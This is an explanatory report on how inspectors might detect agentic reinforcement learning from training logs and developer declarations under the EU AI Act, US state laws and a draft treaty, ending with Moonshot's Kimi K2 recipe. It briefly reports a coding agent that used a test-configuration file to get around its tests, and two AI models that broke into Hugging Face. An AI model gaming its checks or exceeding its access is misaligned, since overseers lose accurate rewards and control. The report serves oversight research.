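# Inspecting training runs and declared recipes for signs of agentic reinforcement learning

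## What agentic reinforcement learning is and what records it leaves

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it use tools to work on tasks over many steps. Each attempt receives a score, and training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring courses of action more likely. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using models, similarly defines the method as multi-step interaction with executable environments, with updates guided by rewards for the task or the process. Much of coding assistants' ability comes from this method, which researchers have also applied to web browsing and online shopping.

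Some people who worry about advanced AI want to stop developers from building autonomous, general-purpose agents but let them build AI that people use as a tool. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would have to examine what a company built, or how it built it, and decide whether the system is an agent or a tool. The records of the training run are one source of evidence.

### Why anyone would inspect for it

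The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published one such scheme in February 2025 under the title *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. It sorts AI systems by how many of three traits they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, as a self-driving car can but GPT-4 cannot. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the model was not specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best.

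A system with none of the traits faces no requirements, and one with a single trait needs safety audits before deployment. For a system with two, the developer must register with a national authority before training, and the authority must approve a numerical bound on the risk before deployment. For a system with all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training, and deployment requires a mathematical proof (formal verification) that the system meets its specification, including an off-switch that nobody can remove. The scheme prohibits training runs above 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations) until an international agreement lifts the cap.

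The institute put OpenAI's o3 model in the two-trait tier, as general and intelligent. Adding autonomy, the only remaining trait, would require the developer to seek permission rather than just register. Agentic reinforcement learning trains for autonomy by rewarding a model for completing many-step tasks through its own actions. Anthony Aguirre, of the same institute, sets the same threshold in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre accepts systems with two of the traits, given major efforts to manage them, but opposes building systems with all three.

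*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) considers the prospect of AI systems that nobody can safely test. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which could plan over long periods far more effectively than people can. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to treat such an agent as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities, and to refuse permission to develop it. They do not specify what level of resources is enough. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest.

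Osogami, a researcher at IBM, thinks that criterion is inadequate because much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation at the time of use. Osogami instead proposes limiting how many steps in a row an agent may take by itself. The limit would be T steps once people know that sequences of up to T − 1 steps carry very low risk. It would apply however the agent was developed, so on this view training records matter little. The objection to FLOP counts is a good one, but it applies less to records that describe what kind of training took place. A cap on steps also stops working as soon as someone runs the weights without it.

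### The stages of training

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large fixed collection, much of it scraped from the web. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example responses to example prompts. In reinforcement learning, the dataset supplies only prompts, the model writes its own responses, and the system scores them to produce a training signal (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026, *RL Systems Mind the Gap*).

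Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If those outputs are recorded working sessions of an agent, the student learns agent behavior by imitation, without any reward. Many recipes combine distillation with reinforcement learning. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), models first learned to imitate 5,000 successful attempts at coding tasks generated by a teacher model, then trained with reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. Because imitation alone can also produce an agent, finding no reinforcement learning in a model's history doesn't show that the model wasn't trained to act as an agent.

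Pre-training and fine-tuning use a dataset that existed before the run and usually still exists after it. Reinforcement learning generates its data during the run, and the method doesn't require keeping a batch once an update has used it, so an inspector may find that the data no longer exists.

### One coding task through one training step

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind 122 training runs for coding agents at Amazon, in enough detail to follow a single task from start to finish. The unit is the rollout, one attempt by the model at a task, from the prompt to the final reward.

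The developer first prepares the tasks. Each consists of an issue (a written description of something to fix), a snapshot of a code repository, a container image holding the software that the repository needs, and a set of tests. Amazon's software now checks before training that the known correct fix passes the tests and that an empty fix fails them. The check removed two tasks on which the empty fix passed. The records at this stage are the list of tasks, the image identifiers and the check results. An inspector could learn from them what kind of work the developer prepared for the model, but not whether the model did it.

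Next, the training job requests a sandbox, an isolated computer in which the model's commands can run without affecting anything else. Here it is a container on a shared cluster, and the cluster's audit log can record the request. The 122 runs created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, about 26,000 per run, and each run used a few dozen images. A log full of short-lived copies of the same few images is conspicuous, but evaluation produces the same pattern. At the end of one set of experiments, the team had each model attempt 112 held-out tasks eight times to measure it rather than train it.

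Agentic training does not always leave this pattern. *SWE-World* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning without containers. One language model simulated the output of each command, another predicted whether the tests would pass, and the agent in training still took up to 150 turns per task. An inspector could not have ruled out agentic training there on the basis of clean container logs.

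The model issues a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and issues another. Files and running processes persist between calls. The trajectory records, in order, the model's outputs, its tool calls, their results and eventually the reward. It is the most direct evidence of whether training was agentic, because anyone reading it can count the steps and see the tools. Amazon's trainer keeps trajectory records, but the small program that executes commands inside each sandbox doesn't log requests, so the sandbox has no second copy to compare them with.

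When the model stops, the trainer extracts its code changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there. The patch leaves out test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to get around the tests. This stage produces the patch, the test output and a verdict, which becomes the reward. An inspector with these records can see that the reward depended on the outcome of a long piece of work.

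One reward means little by itself, so the trainer compares several attempts at the same task. The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Amazon's runs used groups of eight rollouts, generally four groups to an update. Each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

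Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. This happens often. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, for an average of 55 percent of the problems, all of the model's attempts succeeded. A developer's disks can therefore hold thousands of many-step rollouts that never changed the model's weights, and an inspector needs the trainer's log to tell which ones did.

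In the last step, the trainer updates the weights. It raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) that the model produced in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. It also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, to keep one batch from changing the model too much. This step leaves a log of the update and, if the developer saves one, a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. To save time, trainers often push new weights to the model while rollouts are still under way, so different parts of one trajectory can come from different versions of the model. Chen and colleagues let samples fall up to 16 updates behind. Anyone trying to regenerate a trajectory from a checkpoint has to allow for this.

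Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs in three of their four groups of runs, so an inspector who knew just the total compute would hardly notice them.

### Single answers, many steps and finished agents

The term "reinforcement learning" in a declaration, or "GRPO" in a configuration file, does not show whether a model learned to act over many steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning, and explains it as a comparison of several answers to one question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO in this form, with no tools and a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Training on human preferences is similar in that the model writes one reply, a learned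 model of human preferences scores it, and the episode ends.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference formally. Write T for the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. In single-answer training T = 1, and the developer maximizes the expected value of r(a), the score of one answer a. In agentic training T is greater than 1. The model sees only part of the state of the world, its actions include tool calls as well as text, and the world changes in response. The developer then maximizes the expected value of

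R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s is the state at each step, a the action and R the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The formal distinction is clear, but it leads to some awkward classifications. Some systems train a model to call a calculator or run a snippet of code while solving a mathematics problem, and *SENTINEL* counts these as agentic too. An authority would probably care more about a model that runs fifty commands than one that runs two, so it would have to set a threshold. It would also have to count the commands in the trajectories, because a model's tool use can change during training. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the tool calls rose from 20 to 51.

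Whether the finished model is an agent is a separate question. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that there is no consensus definition of "agent." It treats agency as a matter of degree, with more agentic systems pursuing more complex goals in more complex environments, planning and adapting independently, and acting directly on the world. These are properties of behavior, so a training log holds only indirect evidence of them.

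Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, notes that reinforcement learning researchers call whatever they train an agent, a habit that dates back to at least 1995, before deep learning. A more neutral word is policy, meaning a mapping from what a system observes to the probabilities of its possible outputs. One has to study a policy to find out whether it plans internally toward a goal. Turner finds most of the evidence that reinforcement learning in particular creates such planners weak, including the fact that people use it for games and robots, but still leans toward the view that it can combine abilities from pre-training into the pursuit of goals. So an inspector who finds reinforcement learning has not shown that the model plans toward a goal, and Turner also warns that a model with only pre-training is not necessarily safe.

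A reviewer commenting under the essay accepts the point about words but thinks Turner takes it too far. One of the reviewer's definitions of an agent is a system that pursues a goal effectively in a large variety of unfamiliar environments. A policy trained in one environment may be useless in another, so it is not necessarily an agent by this definition. If that is right, an inspector should worry more about the number and variety of environments in the records than about the presence of agentic training.

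Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect developers to move from tools to agents. The first is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the overall speed, so the gain from removing the person grows as the software improves. The second is that agents can be more intelligent, because the skills that let a system choose actions also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, an agent should do at least as well as a tool everywhere. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift.

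Aguirre disagrees about the stakes and holds that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. That may well be true for humanity as a whole, but a developer that has declared a tool still has a commercial reason to train it a little further. Chen and colleagues put the yearly revenue of the six largest coding assistants above $30 billion in mid-2026.

### Records and declarations

| Record | What it could show | What it leaves open |
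|---|---|---|
| Task list, images, tests | What kind of work the developer prepared | Whether the model ever trained on it |
| Sandbox and cluster logs | How many environments ran, and when | Training or evaluation; simulated environments leave no containers |
| Trajectories | Number of steps, tools, results, reward | Whether an update used them; whether the developer kept them all |
| Patches and test output | That the reward depended on the outcome | The same as for trajectories |
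| Trainer settings and update log | Algorithm, group size, number of updates | Single answers or many steps, if read alone |
| Checkpoints | That the weights changed between two dates | Which data changed them |
| Compute accounts | How much computation took place | Its purpose |

A declaration is a developer's statement to an authority about how it trained a model, whether or not the law requires it. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits no training that took place. For example, a developer could declare fine-tuning on 5,000 transcripts and reinforcement learning on mathematics answers, and hand over perfect records of both, but omit a month of agentic training on another cluster. That declaration would be correct but incomplete.

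An inspector can check whether the records are correct by sampling trajectories, rerunning each patch against the tests and comparing the verdict with the log. Honest records will sometimes fail this check. When Yan and colleagues graded 500 known correct patches under varying conditions, 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound internet access. An earlier version of their software could also record a failed command as a success, and they cannot establish how often this happened.

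An inspector can't check whether a declaration is complete by sampling its entries, because a run that the developer left out has no entry. The inspector needs a complete record to compare the declaration against, such as an account of all the computing capacity the developer had over some period, or an unbroken chain of checkpoints. Even people inside a company may lack such a record. Yan and colleagues operate the cluster they describe, but for users outside their own training campaigns they can report only that about ten people ran "at least 299 jobs" in under three months.

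## What developers must declare: the EU AI Act, US state laws and a draft treaty

The law determines which training a developer must declare. If a rule requires only the main stages, a company could arguably comply by reporting "pre-training, then post-training", even if the post-training included a month of agentic reinforcement learning. Legislators did not write the current rules to distinguish agents from tools, so whether the rules cover agentic training depends on their general wording.

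### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company or person, based anywhere, that develops such a model or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk," and the provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

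Every provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, unless its model is free, open-source and without systemic risk. *Annex XI* of the Act lists the contents, which include the training methods and techniques, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A company that had used agentic reinforcement learning could hardly describe these honestly without mentioning it. The amount of detail it must give depends on the model, since Annex XI requires the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model."

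Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that don't sign may comply in other ways. Signatories fill in a *Model Documentation Form*. Its most relevant field covers the design of the training process, and asks for the main stages, the techniques and what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. In the form's sample answer, the model first learns to predict the next word, and the developer then post-trains it for ten passes through a dataset of human preferences.

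A provider describing an agent at the same level of detail might add one sentence, such as "we then trained the model with reinforcement learning on software tasks." That answer would be correct and arguably sufficient. The form has no field for the environments, the tools, the number of steps per attempt or the source of the reward, so an inspector would learn that the provider used reinforcement learning but not whether an episode was one reply or two hundred commands.

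Some of the other fields offer indirect evidence. The provider reports the training time in days and in chip-days, the total compute to two significant figures, the intended uses, and the kinds of systems that others can build the model into, with "autonomous systems" among the examples. It also reports the number of data points, in a unit it defines itself. That count works less well for reinforcement learning than for a fixed collection of text, because in reinforcement learning the model produces its training data during the run.

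The annex has a second section of documentation duties for models with systemic risk. The code that the European Commission (2025) published covers these duties in a separate chapter on safety and security.

The provider normally keeps the completed form. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees it only on request. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and may ask only for the items strictly necessary to its task. Companies that build products on the model automatically receive some fields, but not the one about the training process.

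The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91, obtain access to a model to evaluate it under Article 92, and order corrective measures under Article 93 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). An inspector who suspected undeclared agentic training would probably start with documents, because testing a model shows what it can do but not how it learned to do it.

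According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may do more than the form to make declarations complete, because an engineer who worked on an undeclared run knows that it happened. At present the authorities depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. 高 reports that after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

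### The public summary of training content

Every provider, including providers of open-source models, must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it appears to cover agentic training.

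But its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with rights in the data to enforce them, and the categories reflect this. The provider reports on public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. In the Amazon system's coding task, the code repositories could count as a public dataset or as scraped data, but the rollouts are harder to categorize.

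The section on synthetic data covers data that the provider creates to train a model directly on the outputs of *another* AI model, in particular through distillation or AI feedback. In Amazon's system, the model learned from its own attempts, and ordinary software tests scored them. No other model was involved, so the definition does not seem to fit. It would probably fit SWE-World, which used language models in place of containers. Oddly, this makes agentic training in real containers less visible in the summary than agentic training in simulated ones.

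The last section covers any data that fits nowhere else. A careful provider would describe its rollouts there. But the examples are offline sources, datasets labelled by people, and "human generated data through reinforcement learning," none of which resembles a model fixing bugs by itself, so a provider might well answer "no" in good faith.

The summary's figures would not help detect agentic reinforcement learning either. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and these could plausibly include data that a model generates during training. The AI Office can check that the provider has filled in the template correctly, but does not check whether the provider trained on any particular work. If the provider trains the model further on new data,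 it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### How the EU counts training compute

The rules on compute cover agentic training better than the rules on data do. To find out whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, the provider adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data. Discarded data is included, so if a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

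The same reasoning should apply to rollouts, although the European Commission does not discuss them. Groups of attempts that changed no weights are like the 90 discarded samples, because the company had to generate them to find out which were useful.

A provider can also leave out of its compute count evaluations, experiments that only taught its staff something, the training of any parent model used in distillation, and the training of reward models. For a model without systemic risk, the count is narrower and includes only compute that contributed directly to updating the weights, which arguably excludes generating rollouts.

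A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, even if training has not started. It must report the model's training compute to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. The figure is a single total, accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement, so an agentic stage that used a tenth of the compute would fall within the margin of error. Anyone who obtains the company's chip-hours from another source, such as a cloud bill, can still compare them with the total and ask about any difference.

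### California, New York and the White House

California has two relevant statutes. AB 2013, signed in 2024, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data online. They must state where the datasets came from, whether they bought or licensed any, and whether they used synthetic data generation. The statute defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A rollout fits this definition poorly, because a model's attempt to fix a bug is not meant to resemble an existing dataset. The statute counts fine-tuning as training and does not mention reinforcement learning.

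SB 53, signed in September 2025, mentions reinforcement learning only as something to include in the compute count. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Before deploying such a model, the developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company can write all of these documents without describing its training recipe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and duties due to start in January 2027.

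In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. The outcome matters little for finding agentic training, because none of the three statutes requires developers to disclose how many steps a model took in training or which tools it used.

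The federal government's approach is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor repeats that check, and a committee of the board oversees all of this work. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

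An outside auditor who checks how a company monitors training might need to see training logs. But the auditor's job is to assess whether the controls work, not to establish what kind of training took place, so a company with excellent controls over its agentic reinforcement learning would pass.

### The draft treaty's thresholds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would be much more intrusive. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress toward superintelligent AI until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

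Article IV of the draft sets rules according to the compute in a training run:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval, monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The lowest threshold corresponds to about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The highest is a little below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

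The country hosting a run in the monitored range must report it to the technical body before it begins. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the technical body examine the material under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. One inspector from the United States and one from China must be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training. It can demand checkpoints at any time, including the final model, and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

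The draft treaty clearly covers agentic reinforcement learning, since it defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters and names reinforcement learning and self-play as examples. Access to the code matters most, because an inspector who reads the trainer's code and settings can see whether it starts sandboxes, how many turns it allows and what computes the reward. An EU provider can omit all of this from its 400 words.

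Before a reinforcement learning run starts, the "training data" an inspector could see consists of tasks, environments and graders, because the trajectories do not exist yet. The settings may show that the model was allowed 200 turns, but only the trajectories show what it did. The draft treaty permits monitoring during the run but leaves the details to an annex that has not been written yet. For inspectors to see the trajectories, that annex would have to require the developer to keep them and hand them over.

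According to the notes to Article IV, the post-training ban is meant to stop large modifications of existing models, many of which anyone can download. But the draft treaty defines post-training as any training after pre-training, so as worded the ban covers new models too. The draft also does not specify whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts toward the thresholds, or whether successive runs on one model add up. The Commission's rules for systemic-risk models are clearer on both points, and the treaty could borrow their cumulative total, which includes compute spent generating data.

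### How a whitelist could exclude agentic training

Runs in the monitored range may use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Scher and colleagues don't specify what the whitelist would contain. They want it mainly to catch new methods, since a developer's use of one would show that somebody had done forbidden research. But the definition of "methods" is broad enough for a rule against agents. It includes data curation, data generation and training algorithms, with reinforcement learning as the example.

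The simplest option would be to leave all reinforcement learning off the list. That would be easy to check, but it would also prohibit training on human preferences and on single-answer mathematics, which developers of ordinary chatbots use. Listing approved algorithms by name would not work, because GRPO is used for both agentic and non-agentic training. The entry would also have to describe the episode, for instance "GRPO with one reply per prompt and no tool calls." An inspector could check that against the code, though borderline cases such as the calculator would still need a ruling.

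The list would also need an entry on data, because supervised fine-tuning on an agent's transcripts can also produce an agent. To rule this out, the technical body would have to restrict what the transcripts contain. The definition does not cover prompting because prompting does not change the weights, so a developer could still write software that lets an approved model call tools in a loop.

A whitelist has one clear advantage over a list of banned techniques. It forbids any new way to train agents until the technical body approves it, so nobody has to notice the method first. Harmless new methods also have to wait for approval. That delay matters little to Scher and colleagues, who want to halt most of this research anyway, but it would matter more to people who want AI tools to keep improving.

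### What falls below the reporting line

Developers do not have to report runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, and the whitelist does not apply to those runs. Scher and colleagues justify this threshold by observing that models trained at this scale have so far appeared innocuous. That argument is reasonable for models trained from scratch but much weaker for post-training, where the result depends mostly on the starting model.

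Some arithmetic shows how much room there is. The European Commission gives an approximation for the training compute of large, dense language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 17 billion tokens. The coding runs at Amazon created about 26,000 sandboxes each. Even if every sandbox held a separate rollout, the rollouts could average about 640,000 tokens before the run reached 10^22 FLOP. That average would be lower if the compute used to generate the tokens also counts. So a developer could probably give a strong existing model a lot of agentic training without having to tell anyone and without breaking any rule in Article IV.

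The technical body could lower the threshold, and in an emergency its director-general can lower it immediately for 30 days. A lower threshold that applied only to post-training would fit the problem better, but inspectors would have to deal with many more small runs, most of them harmless.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What the developer hands over | Who receives it | Coverage of agentic reinforcement learning | Legal force |
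|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Description of stages, techniques and objectives; total compute | AI Office, on request | Yes in general terms; no field for steps, tools or environments | Binding; fines since August 2026 |
| EU public summary | Sources of training content | The public | Unclear; a model's own rollouts fit no category well | Binding; fines since August 2026 |
| EU notification above 10^25 FLOP | Compute estimate and method | European Commission | Counted in the total, not shown separately | Binding; fines since August 2026 |
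| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | The public | Not mentioned | State statute |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The public and a state office | Mentioned only for counting compute | State statute |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports | The public and the state | No description of the recipe | State statute, due to start in 2027 |
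| White House accord | Evidence that internal controls work | Outside auditor and the board | Not addressed | Voluntary |
| Draft treaty, Article IV | All code and data; checkpoints on request | Technical body, US and Chinese inspectors | Yes, above 10^22 FLOP | Proposal only |

### Training split between companies

If one company pre-trains a model and another gives it agentic training, their relationship determines whether anyone must declare the second stage under EU law. If the second company works on behalf of the first, its work is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the first company must document it. If a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself.

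If the second company acts for itself, it becomes a provider only when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases.

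Agentic training would rarely be one of them. Suppose the developer of the same 100-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier would reach a third of that compute after training on 5 trillion tokens. If those tokens came from 26,000 rollouts, each rollout would have to be about 190 million tokens long.

The Commission set the threshold high because a great many companies fine-tune models for narrow purposes, and it did not want to burden each of them with a provider's duties. It made the threshold relative to avoid penalising people who modify small models, and it expects more modifiers to cross it as they use more compute. But the rule uses compute to measure how much a model has changed, and agentic training can change what a model does out of proportion to the compute it uses. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission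 could still decide that an agentic modification made with little compute was significant. It would first have to know about the modification, which the company has no duty to report.

Even a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model documents only the modification and names the original model, so an inspector has to combine two companies' files to get the model's full history.

Whoever supplied the computers is likely to have the evidence of such a stage. A cloud company has billing records that show how many chips a customer rented and when, and it may also have the customer's requests for sandboxes. If the modifier used the original developer's fine-tuning service, the developer has the job logs and may also count as the one who made the modification, since it controls the weights. The division between companies matters less under the draft treaty, because each country must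 report every run above the threshold in its territory, whoever carries it out.

### Stages bought from a supplier

A developer can also buy parts of the process, such as environments, a reward model or, for distillation, transcripts of another agent's work. In the EU's public summary, a provider names the main private datasets from third parties only if they are publicly known. It describes the others in general terms, such as whether the data is text or images and what languages it contains. A collection of 5,000 transcripts of an agent repairing software could appear as "text and source code in English."

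The European Commission anticipated part of this problem. If a supplier creates synthetic data for the provider, the provider must report it as synthetic and name the model that generated it, if that model is on the market. The provider must also give some information about unreleased models used to generate data, including its own, a requirement meant partly to prevent circumvention. These rules cover data that the provider ordered, but it is less clear how they apply to transcripts that a supplier had already made and sells to any customer.

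Environments fit the template even less well. The Commission treats a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection of data, but an environment also includes software that runs commands and grades the result. A provider might describe only the tasks and believe its description was complete. The draft treaty would require the developer to hand over the environment's code with the rest of the training code, at least if it had a copy. If the supplier ran the environment on its own servers, the inspector would find little more than a web address in the developer's code.

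The supplier's records would fill most of these gaps. Its contracts and invoices show what it sold and to whom, and a supplier that hosts environments also has logs of each session, with dates and numbers of calls. When the transcripts come from a commercial model, the company that runs the model has usage logs. An inspector can start with the developer's disclosure under AB 2013, which must say whether it bought or licensed datasets, but no rule in force requires the supplier to confirm the answer.

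### Stages under another name

A company can describe its training truthfully without revealing agentic reinforcement learning, because "alignment," "fine-tuning" and "post-training" can all include it. If the company's documentation uses one of these words, the AI Office can ask what the stage consisted of, and the company then has to give a more specific answer or a false one. But the office has to know which word to ask about.

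Labels that exempt a stage from the rules are a bigger problem. The EU does not count evaluation, or exploratory research that only informs staff, toward training compute. These exclusions make sense because neither activity changes the model that the company sells. But container logs look much the same for evaluation and training, so inspectors cannot use them to confirm that a company chose the right label.

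The best evidence of whether a run was training or evaluation is in the storage system and the trainer's log, because training produces new weights and evaluation leaves them unchanged. If a company declared a month of evaluation, an inspector could compare the checkpoints from before and after it. On the EU's form, a provider that distributes its weights can include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. The hash identifies only the released model, not earlier checkpoints, and the Act does not require the provider to keep those in the way that drug manufacturers must keep the raw data behind their filings.

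The label "internal use" also has legal consequences, because the Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that they have nothing to declare if they never sell an agent. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An agent that writes the code for a commercial service might therefore qualify, while one that only helps researchers with experiments might not. Inspectors could determine how a company used an agent from its usage logs and its staff's accounts of their work.

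The draft treaty counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as a training run, whatever the company calls it and whether or not it sells the result. It also does not rely on developers to volunteer every run. Article V requires countries to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, and to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Countries must announce transfers 14 days ahead, and the technical body can demand records of who had custody of the chips. An inspector could use the register to calculate a facility's computing capacity and ask what the chips were doing when no declared run was using them. Smaller clusters are exempt from the register, although 16 H100s can do enough training in about a week to reach the reporting threshold.

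## A published recipe read as a declaration: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its Kimi models, describes its training in far more detail than fits in the 400 words that the EU's form recommends. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), covers a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, built to use tools. The company's Kimi Team wrote the report for other researchers, but an inspector can read it as a declaration and ask how much it establishes about agentic training.

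### What Moonshot discloses

The team pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on example responses, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Both later stages involved tools.

For the fine-tuning examples, the team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It used language models to generate over 20,000 more, in areas such as financial trading and robot control. The team then generated thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria for success. Language models simulated the users, and a simulator stood in for the tools, keeping track of what earlier calls had changed and sometimes making a call fail. A language model graded each trajectory against its rubric, and the team kept only the successes.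 For coding, it also used real sandboxes and tests. The pipeline can produce tens of thousands of examples, all of which train the model by imitation.

The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, logic puzzles, complicated instructions, factual accuracy, safety and programming. For software engineering, the team built tasks from GitHub issues and pull requests and used tests to determine the reward. Its system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own answers, and the reward was based on these judgments.

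Each attempt also had a token budget based on the type of task. If an attempt went over its budget, the software cut it off and applied a penalty. The team writes that single trajectories "can be extremely long," so its trainer can pause an unfinished attempt and resume it in the next round of training.

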